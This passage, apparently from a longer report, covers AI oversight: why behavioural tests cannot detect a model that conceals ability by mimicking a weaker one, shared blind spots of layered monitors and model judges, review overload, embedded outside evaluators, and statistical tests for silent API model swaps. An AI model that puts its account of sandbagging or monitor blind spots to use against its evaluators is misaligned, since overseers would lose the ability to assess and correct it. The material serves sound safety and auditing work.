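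One examinee reads both the reasoning and the answer, always replies with a valid solution that has the right final answer, and passes on all 20 inputs. Another reads only the final answer and gives the same replies. The judge cannot tell from those replies which of the two can read the reasoning. Mahran calls this emulation from above, where an agent that makes every distinction its evaluator makes can behave as if it made no others. Formally, if P_A(s) is what evaluator A perceives of an input s and P_B(s) is what examinee B perceives, there is a function h with P_A(s) = h(P_B(s)). The function discards B's extra distinctions, so B can reproduce any behaviour that depends only on what A perceives.

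A third examinee misreads every 8 as a 3, so it has to give the same reply to two solutions that differ only in whether one digit is an 8 or a 3. Detection from below works here if the evaluator tries both solutions and no single reply is acceptable for both, because the judge can tell an 8 from a 3 and will reject at least one of the replies.

Together, the two results mean that a pass establishes only a lower bound on the distinctions an examinee makes. An examinee that passes on every input makes at least the distinctions its evaluator makes, but may make any number of others. More rigorous testing with the same evaluator does not raise this bound, but using an evaluator that makes more distinctions can.

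Suppose the insurer repeats its false-claim test after the switch, but the marker checks only whether the invoices add up. A crude forgery and one that would deceive an investigator both get full marks, so the improvement goes unnoticed. A fraud investigator marking the test could tell them apart. If the old assistant failed under the investigator's marking and the new one passes, the insurer has good evidence of an ability it should now plan for, although the old model might have had it too if the testers prompted it badly. If the new assistant also fails, the insurer learns much less, because the new model may lack the ability, need a better prompt or be holding back.

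If a capable model deliberately conceals its ability by exactly reproducing the behaviour of a weaker one, no evaluator that relies on behaviour can distinguish them. Treating failure on the echo test as a sign of concealment would make things worse, because an evaluator that tried every input would flag every honestly weaker model and miss any model posing as the evaluator's equal.

These results depend on strong assumptions:

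- Each reply depends only on the current input as the agent perceives it, which excludes agents that remember earlier tests.
- The guaranteed floor requires the evaluator to try every input, which is impossible in practice.
- Partitions are exact, whereas real systems distinguish some inputs only most of the time.
- The theory shows that an emulating reply exists. A real model would also have to compute it, know enough about the evaluator and have some reason to use it.

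Random replies weaken the guarantee further, because an examinee that cannot distinguish two inputs may still pass on both by luck. The probability of this is at most one quarter, and testing each input m times lowers that bound to 4⁻ᵐ.

Applying the theory to language models is also a problem because it measures the ability to tell inputs apart, which a task requires but which doesn't guarantee success. A program that only copies its input can distinguish every input and pass the echo test, yet do nothing else. Since language models can copy their prompts, Mahran accepts that detection from below is of little use for them. The floor is therefore less informative than it first appears. The claim that there is no ceiling is better supported because it depends on little of the theory. Two systems that reply identically to everything will get identical marks on any test of their replies.

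The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026. It reinterprets other researchers' experiments and makes three untested predictions. It does not show how often real models conceal abilities or how precisely they can do so. Those questions require experiments on concealment.

### Actual and observable drift

Whereas Mahran compares an evaluator with a model at one moment, Tallam compares a system with its own past. Tallam divides an agent's state into five parts: its pretraining, its later alignment training, its description of itself, its memory and any further changes to its weights. Actual drift between times t₀ and t₁ adds up how far each part z⁽ˡ⁾ has moved, weighted by its importance for safety:

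D(t₀, t₁) = Σ αₗ dₗ(z⁽ˡ⁾ at t₀, z⁽ˡ⁾ at t₁)

Observable drift is the distance between the two projections, D_obs = d_O(O(x at t₀), O(x at t₁)). Tallam considers oversight in trouble when D grows much faster than D_obs. The changes in the third premise are the extreme case, in which D is positive and D_obs is zero. Nobody can calculate D for a real system, because there is no agreed way to choose the weights or measure the distance between two versions of a network. The distinction is useful mainly as a reminder that a layer's measurements may stay stable because they miss changes in the system.

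Tallam's experiment with GPT-4.1 mini included a test of this gap. After replacing the agent's careful self-description with a decisive one, Tallam ran it through exchanges in which the user kept asking for speed and few caveats, and the agent chose which exchanges to store in memory. Tallam then restored the careful description and left the memory in place. A judge model, GPT-4.1, scored the replies to the five evaluation tasks from 1 to 7:

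| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive trait | Match with the current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, with memory | Decisive | Accumulated | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Careful | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The decisive trait had risen by 5.0 points, and 3.4 points of that increase (68%) remained after the restoration. A control that compared the current self-description with the approved text would have detected no difference.

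The cause is less clear than the ratio suggests. In one exchange, the user asked the agent to remember that speed and momentum matter more to this team than completeness. If the agent stored that request, it may simply have been doing what the user wanted, and a reviewer could have read the request in its memory. Tallam did not test restoring the description while also clearing the memory, or building up the same memories under the careful description. The small set of tasks is also a weakness, and the judge was another OpenAI model.

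Tallam then ran a pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and no judge. The memory was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Tallam used numerical representations of the texts to measure how far each reply was in meaning from the control reply. For GPT-4o mini, the reverted replies were on average 78% as far from the control as the replies with both the edit and the memory. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was 80%.

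These figures are hard to interpret, although they look like a replication. On GPT-4o mini, the reverted replies were 0.149 from the control, about as far as replies with the edited description and no memory (0.153). Tallam acknowledges that any change to the model's input text might move its replies by that much. The control's distance is zero only because Tallam compared each control reply with itself, so the pilot does not show how much two runs of the control would differ. GPT-4o mini's replies averaged 1,580 characters in the control and 575 after the restoration, possibly because the model was copying the short style of the stored answers.

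The experiments illustrate that restoring the most visible part of a system does not necessarily restore its behaviour. They don't measure capability. The altered behaviour was plain in the replies, so a layer could have detected it by checking them, but not by checking only the self-description.

### Five conditions for detection

The argument and the objections to it lead to five conditions that a layer must meet if it is to detect a capability change from inputs and outputs:

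1. The change must reach the layer's inputs. If O(x) and O(x′) are the same on the traffic that the layer receives, no analysis of that traffic will separate them. Probing and richer logs are both ways of meeting this condition.
2. The layer must be able to tell the difference. A marker who checks only whether invoices add up gives a crude forgery and a convincing one the same score, although the two documents differ on the page.
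3. A known baseline must exist. A good reply today is evidence of a change only if someone knows how the approved version handled the same kind of request, under the same prompt and settings.
4. The difference must be interpretable as capability. Longer replies, for instance, need not come from a more able assistant.
5. The model must not be concealing the change. If it reproduces its earlier behaviour exactly, its replies contain no evidence of the new ability, and the evaluator needs a source of information that the model does not control.

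A vendor's announcement can satisfy the first condition when the question is only whether the model has changed. The insurer would still need the other four conditions to work out whether the assistant had improved at anything relevant to the approval.

In daily operation, each of the insurer's layers fails at a different point. The filter judges each request and reply separately against its list of rules, so it has no baseline. The log monitor has a baseline, but a shift in reply length or error rate does not identify a change in any particular ability. A reviewer could recognise a convincing false claim as something the old assistant could not have produced, but only if one appeared in the sample. The auditor reads the memo and the configuration, neither of which reflects the change. The nightly false-claim test comes closest to meeting all five conditions, provided that a fraud investigator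 marks the answers, the insurer keeps the old assistant's answers for comparison, and the model answers as well as it can.

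## Why several layers can share one blind spot

Each of the insurer's layers misses the assistant's new ability for a different reason, and adding more layers may not fix this. Safety engineers call layered oversight defence in depth. They often explain it with the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up.

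Layering protections depends on the layers failing on different occasions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten protections that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, that rises to one time in ten, the same as with a single protection.

Dung and Mai compare seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure conditions, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, but layers of any kind add less protection when they can fail under the same conditions.

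### Partly shared failures

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of cases. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. If they all miss the same cases, that figure is 10%. Real layers usually fall between these extremes.

Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of cases, and half of those misses come from a common cause that makes all three miss. That cause is present in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each layer independently misses about 5.3%. The three layers together then miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5% of cases, which is fifty times the 0.1% they would miss if all their misses were independent.

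| Share of each layer's misses due to the common cause | Missed by all of three layers | Missed by all of four layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| One tenth | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Half | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Each layer misses 10% of cases in every row, so an organisation that tests its layers one at a time cannot tell which row describes them. It has to run all the layers on the same cases and count how often they all miss the same one. The table also shows that a fourth layer with the same weakness catches almost nothing the other three miss once the common cause accounts for a tenth or more of the misses.

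### Common causes at the insurer

The log monitor and the human reviewers work from the same stored records. If the logging software cuts off long conversations, both will miss a forged document near the end of one. The policy filter processes live text, so this fault would not affect it.

Three of the insurer's layers also depend on what one old test found about false claims. The filter's rules, the reviewers' instructions and the memo that the auditor checks all reflect that finding, so when it goes out of date, all three layers have the same gap.

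Relying on the vendor's own evaluation creates a similar problem, and an outside evaluation may not solve it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators get only black-box access, and that companies often update systems without giving these evaluators access to reassess them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers also decide who gets access and in what form. The vendor's report and the outside report may therefore both describe an outdated version of the model, tested under conditions the vendor set.

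The insurer could also introduce a common cause while trying to improve its oversight. It might have a language model, called a model judge, grade every conversation, including those its reviewers never read. If the judge and the assistant request the vendor's model by the same name, the overnight switch replaces the model behind both. The grades before and after the switch then come from different judges, so a change in the average could come from either the assistant or the judge.

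### Judges that share the model's mistakes

Using a different model as the judge avoids this problem, but the two models may still make similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine judges on answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard problems in 14 fields. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to each judge's.

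That measure is κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp). Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, and c_exp is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies as those two would do so. Subtracting c_exp is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would.

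Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, since an accurate model tends to agree with an accurate judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

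Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They acknowledge they have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks, because that would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do so. Newer models have also long since replaced the ones they tested.

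Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in much newer models. They had models judge which of two replies was better and measured the correlation ρ between the judges' errors. A panel of n judges is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 test pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three judges were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

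Choosing frontier judges from different vendors did not reduce the correlation between them. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different vendors and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open model was only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8.

However, a panel whose judges are more independent doesn't always give better verdicts. By majority vote, the three frontier judges were right on 93.3% of the pairs, and the mixed panel of eleven on 91.5%. The mixed panel did better on a second set of 300 pairs about safety, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues could not identify why frontier models share errors, though adjusting for the difficulty of the pairs hardly changed the correlation between the models' errors on the first set.

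Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Together, they provided only as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people often disagree about such items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

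Different judges may also fail together because they follow the same instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 items on which one judge had been confidently wrong. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. This may be because the wording of the marking criterion pointed every judge to the same wrong answer. An insurer that gave nine judges one badly worded rubric could have the same problem.

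These studies measure grading errors, not failures to detect a capability change. They give good reason not to treat agreement among model judges as independent confirmation, but they do not show how often several judges would miss the same new ability.

### What an added monitor contributes

A monitor separates two situations if it produces different readings for them. According to Mahran, adding a monitor increases what the whole group can distinguish if and only if the new monitor separates at least one pair of situations that no existing monitor separates.

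A group of monitors separates two situations when at least one of its members does, so adding a monitor that separates only pairs the group already separates doesn't expand what the group can detect. Pooling the layers' reports doesn't help, because if every layer produces the same reading in both situations, the combined report is also the same.

The insurer's three daily layers cover some pairs but not others:

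| Pair of situations | Policy filter | Log monitor | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply with a phrase on the filter's list, and one without it | Separates | Does not | Separate, if they sample it |
| A month of replies of normal length, and a month of much longer ones | Does not | Separates | May notice |
| A crude forged invoice, and a convincing one | Does not | Does not | Separate, if they sample it |
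| A month of ordinary replies from an assistant that can forge invoices, and the same replies from one that cannot | Does not | Does not | Do not |

A second filter with the same rules would add nothing. A model judge that grades every conversation could tell crude forgeries from convincing ones in the 99% of conversations that reviewers never read, if it is good enough. Only a layer with a different source of evidence can separate the last pair. The nightly false-claim test is such a layer, if the assistant makes a real attempt.

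This condition shows whether an added monitor could help, but not how much. A monitor might meet it by distinguishing two situations that never arise. The condition also applies only if monitors make no random errors. A second reviewer who reads the same conversation may catch something that a tired first reviewer missed, even though both can draw the same distinctions.

### Work that is too good for its judge

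A capability gain can also weaken the layer that should detect it. At the insurer, the reviewers could have caught a crude forgery, but the new model's forgeries look like real documents, so reviewers recognise them less often.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight assumes an overseer who can evaluate the system independently, and that this assumption fails as the system becomes more capable. Rost rates six kinds of governance. The least capable system is COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its estimates are hardly better than those of untrained volunteers. Outsiders cannot examine it, mainly because its method is a trade secret, so requiring disclosure would largely solve the problem. Disclosure helps less with frontier models, which can detect a test and change their behaviour, or may take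 part in the governance process themselves. The ratings come from one analyst, and Rost accepts that six cases cannot separate the effect of capability from that of weak institutions.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, correcting the judge's bias can at most halve the number of answers that need a known correct mark. An organisation that upgrades its assistant but not its judge therefore cannot expect the judge to replace most human marking.

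Upgrading the judge as well may increase the errors it shares with the assistant. Hossain and colleagues' small open judges made fairly independent errors but were right only about 65% of the time. An organisation may therefore have to choose between a judge that makes many independent errors and one that makes fewer but shares them with the assistant.

### Work that outruns its reviewers

Even if reviewers can still judge the work, there may be too much of it to read. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, models a software team whose AI agents make r changes a week. Each change relies on k pieces of knowledge about the project, such as an earlier design decision, and each piece is out of date with probability s. People can review c changes a week, and a review catches a change that relies on outdated knowledge with probability d. The number of such changes that escape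 review each week is:

E = r × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ] × (1 − ρd), where ρ = min(1, c/r)

The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the k pieces is out of date, and ρ is the share of changes that people review. Gholinejad's illustrative values include k = 5, s = 0.05 and d = 0.8. If the team can review 100 changes a week, the formula gives:

| Changes per week | Share reviewed | Changes relying on outdated knowledge | Changes that escape review |
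|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 11 | 2 |
| 100 | 100% | 23 | 5 |
| 200 | 50% | 45 | 27 |
| 400 | 25% | 90 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 226 | 208 |

Each extra change adds an average of 0.045 escapes below the review limit and 0.226 above it, as if nobody reviewed the extra work. Doubling the output from 100 to 200 changes therefore multiplies the escapes by six.

Gholinejad stresses that this is a model with illustrative values, not a measurement. A change that relies on outdated knowledge is also not always wrong. The formula keeps d fixed, although harder-to-understand changes would lower it. If output doubled to 200 and reviewers caught only 40% of the problems in the changes they read, 36 changes would escape instead of 27.

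The insurer could exceed its own limit without changing any control. Its reviewers read about 100 of 10,000 conversations a month. If the new assistant does so well that managers send it 100,000 conversations a month, the same staff will read about one in a thousand.

Capping the agents' output would keep the review share at 100%, but the team would lose the extra work. Gholinejad prefers to check every change automatically and search regularly for outdated records, and has built a tool, OSTEON, to do both. The paper reports no measured effect of the tool, and Gholinejad acknowledges that an automatic check will pass a change that agrees with an outdated record nobody has flagged. The insurer's filter has the same weakness, because it checks every reply against rules based on the old test.

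### Separate judgement and access

If layers fail together because they share a source, one remedy is to have someone outside the organisation judge the system. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that this separation is essential. A system cannot verify its own self-evaluation, because anything that corrupts the system may corrupt the evaluation too. Sawaf accepts self-evaluation only where the evaluator's failures are independent of the system's, and points out that other industries learned through failure to separate the two roles. For example, companies cannot use their own employees as financial auditors, and drug manufacturers cannot approve their own products.

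The main objection is that independent outsiders may be poorly informed, since only the developer can examine the model at work. Sawaf replies that an outside judge can also have deep access. The proposal is a layer between the system and its users that checks every input and output and that the operator cannot control.

That reply is only partly convincing. The proposed layer would stop a vendor from switching off a control or ignoring its verdict. But it would still receive only inputs and outputs, so it would be no better than the insurer's layers at telling situations apart, regardless of who ran it. Sawaf has not tested the design and leaves the technical details to a later paper.

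AI companies have begun to try placing outside evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes evaluators who have similar access to internal systems, staff and unpublished information as employees who do similar work. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, ran the first pilot in March 2026. These evaluators can obtain evidence that customers can't get from their own filters or logs, including evidence from the model's internals.

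They also depend on the company for that access. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluation in September 2026, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that evaluation still relies on developers' goodwill and that developers control its terms. The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two unnamed people, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were concerned about trade secrets, which can overlap with information about a model's risks.

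Both companies disputed parts of that account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators control their own conclusions and what they publish if they have worked with it before, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over full reports, but redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major. A customer such as the insurer would receive only the published report. If a redaction removed the evidence of a new ability, every control the insurer based on that report would have the same gap.

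## Statistical tests for whether the served model has changed

The insurer can check for itself whether the vendor's model name still refers to the model it approved. It can send the API the same prompts every night and compare the replies with those it collected before the launch. The software usually picks each token at random from several likely ones, so even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently. The insurer therefore has to test whether the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain.

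### Two samples and two kinds of error

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the approved model gives reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the model now behind the API. The tester knows neither distribution but can sample from both. The null hypothesis is that P = Q on the chosen prompts. A two-sample test computes a number that tends to be larger the more the two samples differ, and raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold.

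A test can raise an alarm when the model hasn't changed, and it can miss a real change. The tester sets the false-alarm rate, α, in advance. The test's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when the model has changed.

Testers often set the threshold by shuffling the samples. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so the tester pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the test statistic, perhaps a thousand times. With α at 5%, the test raises an alarm if the original statistic exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. A 5% false alarm rate may suit a single experiment, but a nightly test would produce about 18 false alarms a year and an hourly test about 440, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter threshold.

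If the developer has published the weights, the tester can draw the reference sample from a local copy. The insurer rents a closed model, so it can only use replies it collected from the API before the switch.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, stated the problem in this form. In their main experiments they took 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long, from each of two models. For any two continuations of the same extract, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is, up to scaling:

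MMD = (average matches within P) + (average matches within Q) − 2 × (average matches between P and Q)

Suppose two replies from the approved model match at 12 positions on average, two replies from the current model also match at 12, and a reply from the approved model matches a reply from the current model at 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If all the replies came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero.

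At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against versions that were quantised or carried a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code, so the prompts don't have to be about the subject on which the model changed. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 models, the test detected every swap outside the Llama family and roughly three in four of the hardest swaps within it.

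In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as one provider serves it) from nine companies offering Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 of them, at less than $1 per audit. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo did. These results are too old to describe the same companies today. Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection.

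### Legitimate differences in serving

Honest providers serve the same model with different numerical precisions, temperatures (a setting for how randomly the software picks tokens), repetition penalties and default instructions. Even with fixed settings, the model's token probabilities shift slightly depending on the hardware and the other requests it processes at the same time.

A fair test therefore has to treat many distributions as "unchanged". Gao and colleagues accepted two, the Llama weights at full precision and at half precision, and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. This is a composite null hypothesis, meaning that the replies come from some legitimate configuration, but the tester doesn't know which. Adding a configuration to the list prevents some false alarms, but it also makes the test more likely to miss a changed model whose replies resemble that configuration's.

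Two later papers show how badly Model Equality Testing can perform when it is calibrated to too narrow or too broad a range of configurations. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, calibrated it to one reference configuration and then varied the instructions, temperature and retrieved documents. It raised false alarms in 29 of 30 trials in which the model was the one claimed. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, calibrated it to at least 16 legitimate configurations. It then failed to detect any case in which a provider answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model. Both papers promote competing methods and adapted the older test to their own conditions, so a careful user might get better results. Their findings still agree that broader calibration reduces false alarms but makes substitutions harder to detect.

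The insurer's problem is easier because the insurer compares an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. Any undocumented default affects both samples equally until the vendor changes it.

### Ranking replies against a local copy

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a method for models with published weights:

1. Send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the API once.
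2. Generate 100 replies to each prompt with a local copy of the model.
3. Score every reply by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its tokens come, using the average logarithm of their ranks.
4. Find the position of the API's score among the 100 local scores. If it is higher than 37 of them, its percentile is 0.37.
5. Test whether the 100 percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1.

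If the API serves the same model, its reply is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones. For the last step, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which measures how far the sorted percentiles r₍₁₎ … r₍ₙ₎ are from an evenly spaced set:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

The reported power is an average over every possible share of substituted replies, from none to all. It was between 0.39 and 0.64 against models quantised to 4 bits per weight, and between 0.05 and 0.13 against 8-bit versions. The false-alarm rate was also 0.05, so at the low end of the 8-bit range the test did no better than random alarms. Average power was much higher, at 0.86 to 0.90, when a hidden instruction told the model to ignore its safety rules.

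On commercial services, the test flagged two of four endpoints. The older test, Model Equality Testing, flagged a third, where the provider's software was dropping the space at the start of each reply and so shifting every character by one position. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the older test's alarm rate fell from 100% to 21%.

The insurer can't use the rank test because only the vendor has the weights.

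### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return each token along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates. These show how strongly the model favoured each candidate, so each request provides more information than the chosen tokens alone would.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token. They repeat the request, average the log-probability of each candidate token i in the earlier period (āᵢ) and the later one (b̄ᵢ), and calculate the mean gap over all m candidates:

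S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Averaging is necessary because the log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. Shuffling then shows whether S is larger than this variation would produce.

The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that its statistic is higher for an altered model than for the original. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Log-probability tracking, the new method, scored 0.915, and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. The new method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, meaning one adjustment of the weights after one example conversation. Like the other methods, it was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a lighter kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less at each step.

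They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they required the statistic to exceed its running average by at least 12 standard deviations. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two would not share details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. No provider has confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes.

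The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many providers' models, returned them.

### Inputs where two tokens tie

B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) gets similar sensitivity from text alone. At temperature zero, the software picks the model's most likely token, so a small change in the weights will not alter the choice when one token leads clearly. But when two tokens are tied, repeated requests return each about half the time, and the same small change can make every request return the same one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls prompts that produce such ties border inputs.

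Their theory explains why ties are useful. With n samples, the smallest change in the weights that a test can detect is proportional to 1/√n, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many samples. It also depends on the prompt's signal-to-noise ratio. As the temperature approaches zero, this ratio falls to zero for a prompt with one leading token, but with an exact tie it grows without limit for almost any direction of change in the weights. Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and variation between runs make them common in practice.

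The method has three steps:

1. Send many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each answer appears.
3. Later, send the same five prompts three times each and compare the answers with the record.

Testing only one prompt would produce too many false alarms. If two tokens are evenly tied, an unchanged model gives the same answer three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, which looks like a change. This would happen on all five prompts in only about one test in a thousand.

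B3IT had an AUC of 0.90 across altered versions of nine open models, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. The next best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for 78% of 131 live endpoints. In an earlier run, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January, the company redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who kept requesting the old name would have been in the insurer's position, except that Together AI had announced the switch.

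The 131 endpoints were cheap, so the results are weaker evidence about the most capable models. B3IT also depends on reading the start of the model's output, and it failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning.

| Method | What the tester needs | API requests in one test | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text of replies | 250 | $146 for 25 requests an hour |
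| Rank-based uniformity test | Text of replies and a local copy of the weights | 100 | Not reported |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 10 in the benchmark, 24 on live endpoints | $0.14 for one request an hour |
| B3IT | First token of each reply, at the lowest temperature | 15 | $2.20 for 15 requests an hour |

At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, log-probability tracking and B3IT cost about the same per request, and both are cheap enough for an insurer to run continuously.

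### Changes that affect only some replies

A vendor may send only part of its traffic to a different model, for example during a gradual launch or at busy times. Faults can also affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues report in the B3IT paper that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded replies to as many as 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, write the result as a mixture. If a share π of requests goes to an alternative model with distribution A, then:

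Q = (1 − π)P + πA, and so Q − P = π(A − P)

If a substitute model answers 10% of requests, every difference between the API and the approved model is a tenth of what it would be under full substitution. Random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so keeping the same ratio of difference to error at a share π takes 1/π² times as many samples as full substitution. A 25% share needs 16 times as many, a 10% share 100 times and a 5% share 400 times.

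Suppose the approved model begins a certain letter with "Dear" 50% of the time and another model does so 60% of the time. A tester who knows the 50% figure exactly and uses a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 265 replies for a 95% chance of detecting a full switch to the other model. If only one reply in ten comes from the other model, "Dear" appears 51% of the time, and the tester needs about 27,000 replies for the same chance of detection.

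The hundredfold rule applies to tests that compare averages or overall frequencies. The increase can be smaller for a test that looks for individual replies the approved model would hardly ever write. Suppose such replies never come from the approved model but make up half of the alternative's output. If the alternative answers every request, five requests give at least a 95% chance of receiving one. Reaching that chance takes 59 requests, about 12 times as many, if the alternative answers only 10% of them.

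API-TAIL works roughly this way. Mei and colleagues, who work at a company called TokenRhythm Technologies, score each reply with a local copy of the claimed model. The surprisal sₜ of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, Hₜ is the surprisal that the model would expect at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. The reply's score is:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

Legitimate differences in serving tend to shift the scores of the whole batch together, so the method first finds the single temperature that brings the batch's average score closest to zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. Some replies from legitimate configurations also score above 3, so the alarm threshold has to allow for every such configuration on the list. The test raised an alarm when the count exceeded five to eight replies out of 200.

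On 26 honest commercial endpoints, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. Power depended heavily on how closely the substitute resembled the claimed model:

| Claimed model and reply length | Substitute | 5% share, 200 requests | 10% share, 200 requests | 10% share, 400 requests | 25% share, 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
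| Gemma-4-31B, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Previous release, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Previous release, from another provider | 9% | 33% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. This is discouraging for customers because a gradual upgrade mixes neighbouring versions like these. The same older model was far easier to detect when a different company served it (last row), and this difference is unexplained. API-TAIL also needs the published weights, so the insurer could not use it on the vendor's closed model.

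### Audits of relays and resellers

Relays are companies that resell access to other developers' models. A relay can profit by charging for an expensive model and serving a cheap one. A tester can audit a relay by comparing its replies with those from the developer's official API. This doesn't require access to the weights, so it works on closed models.

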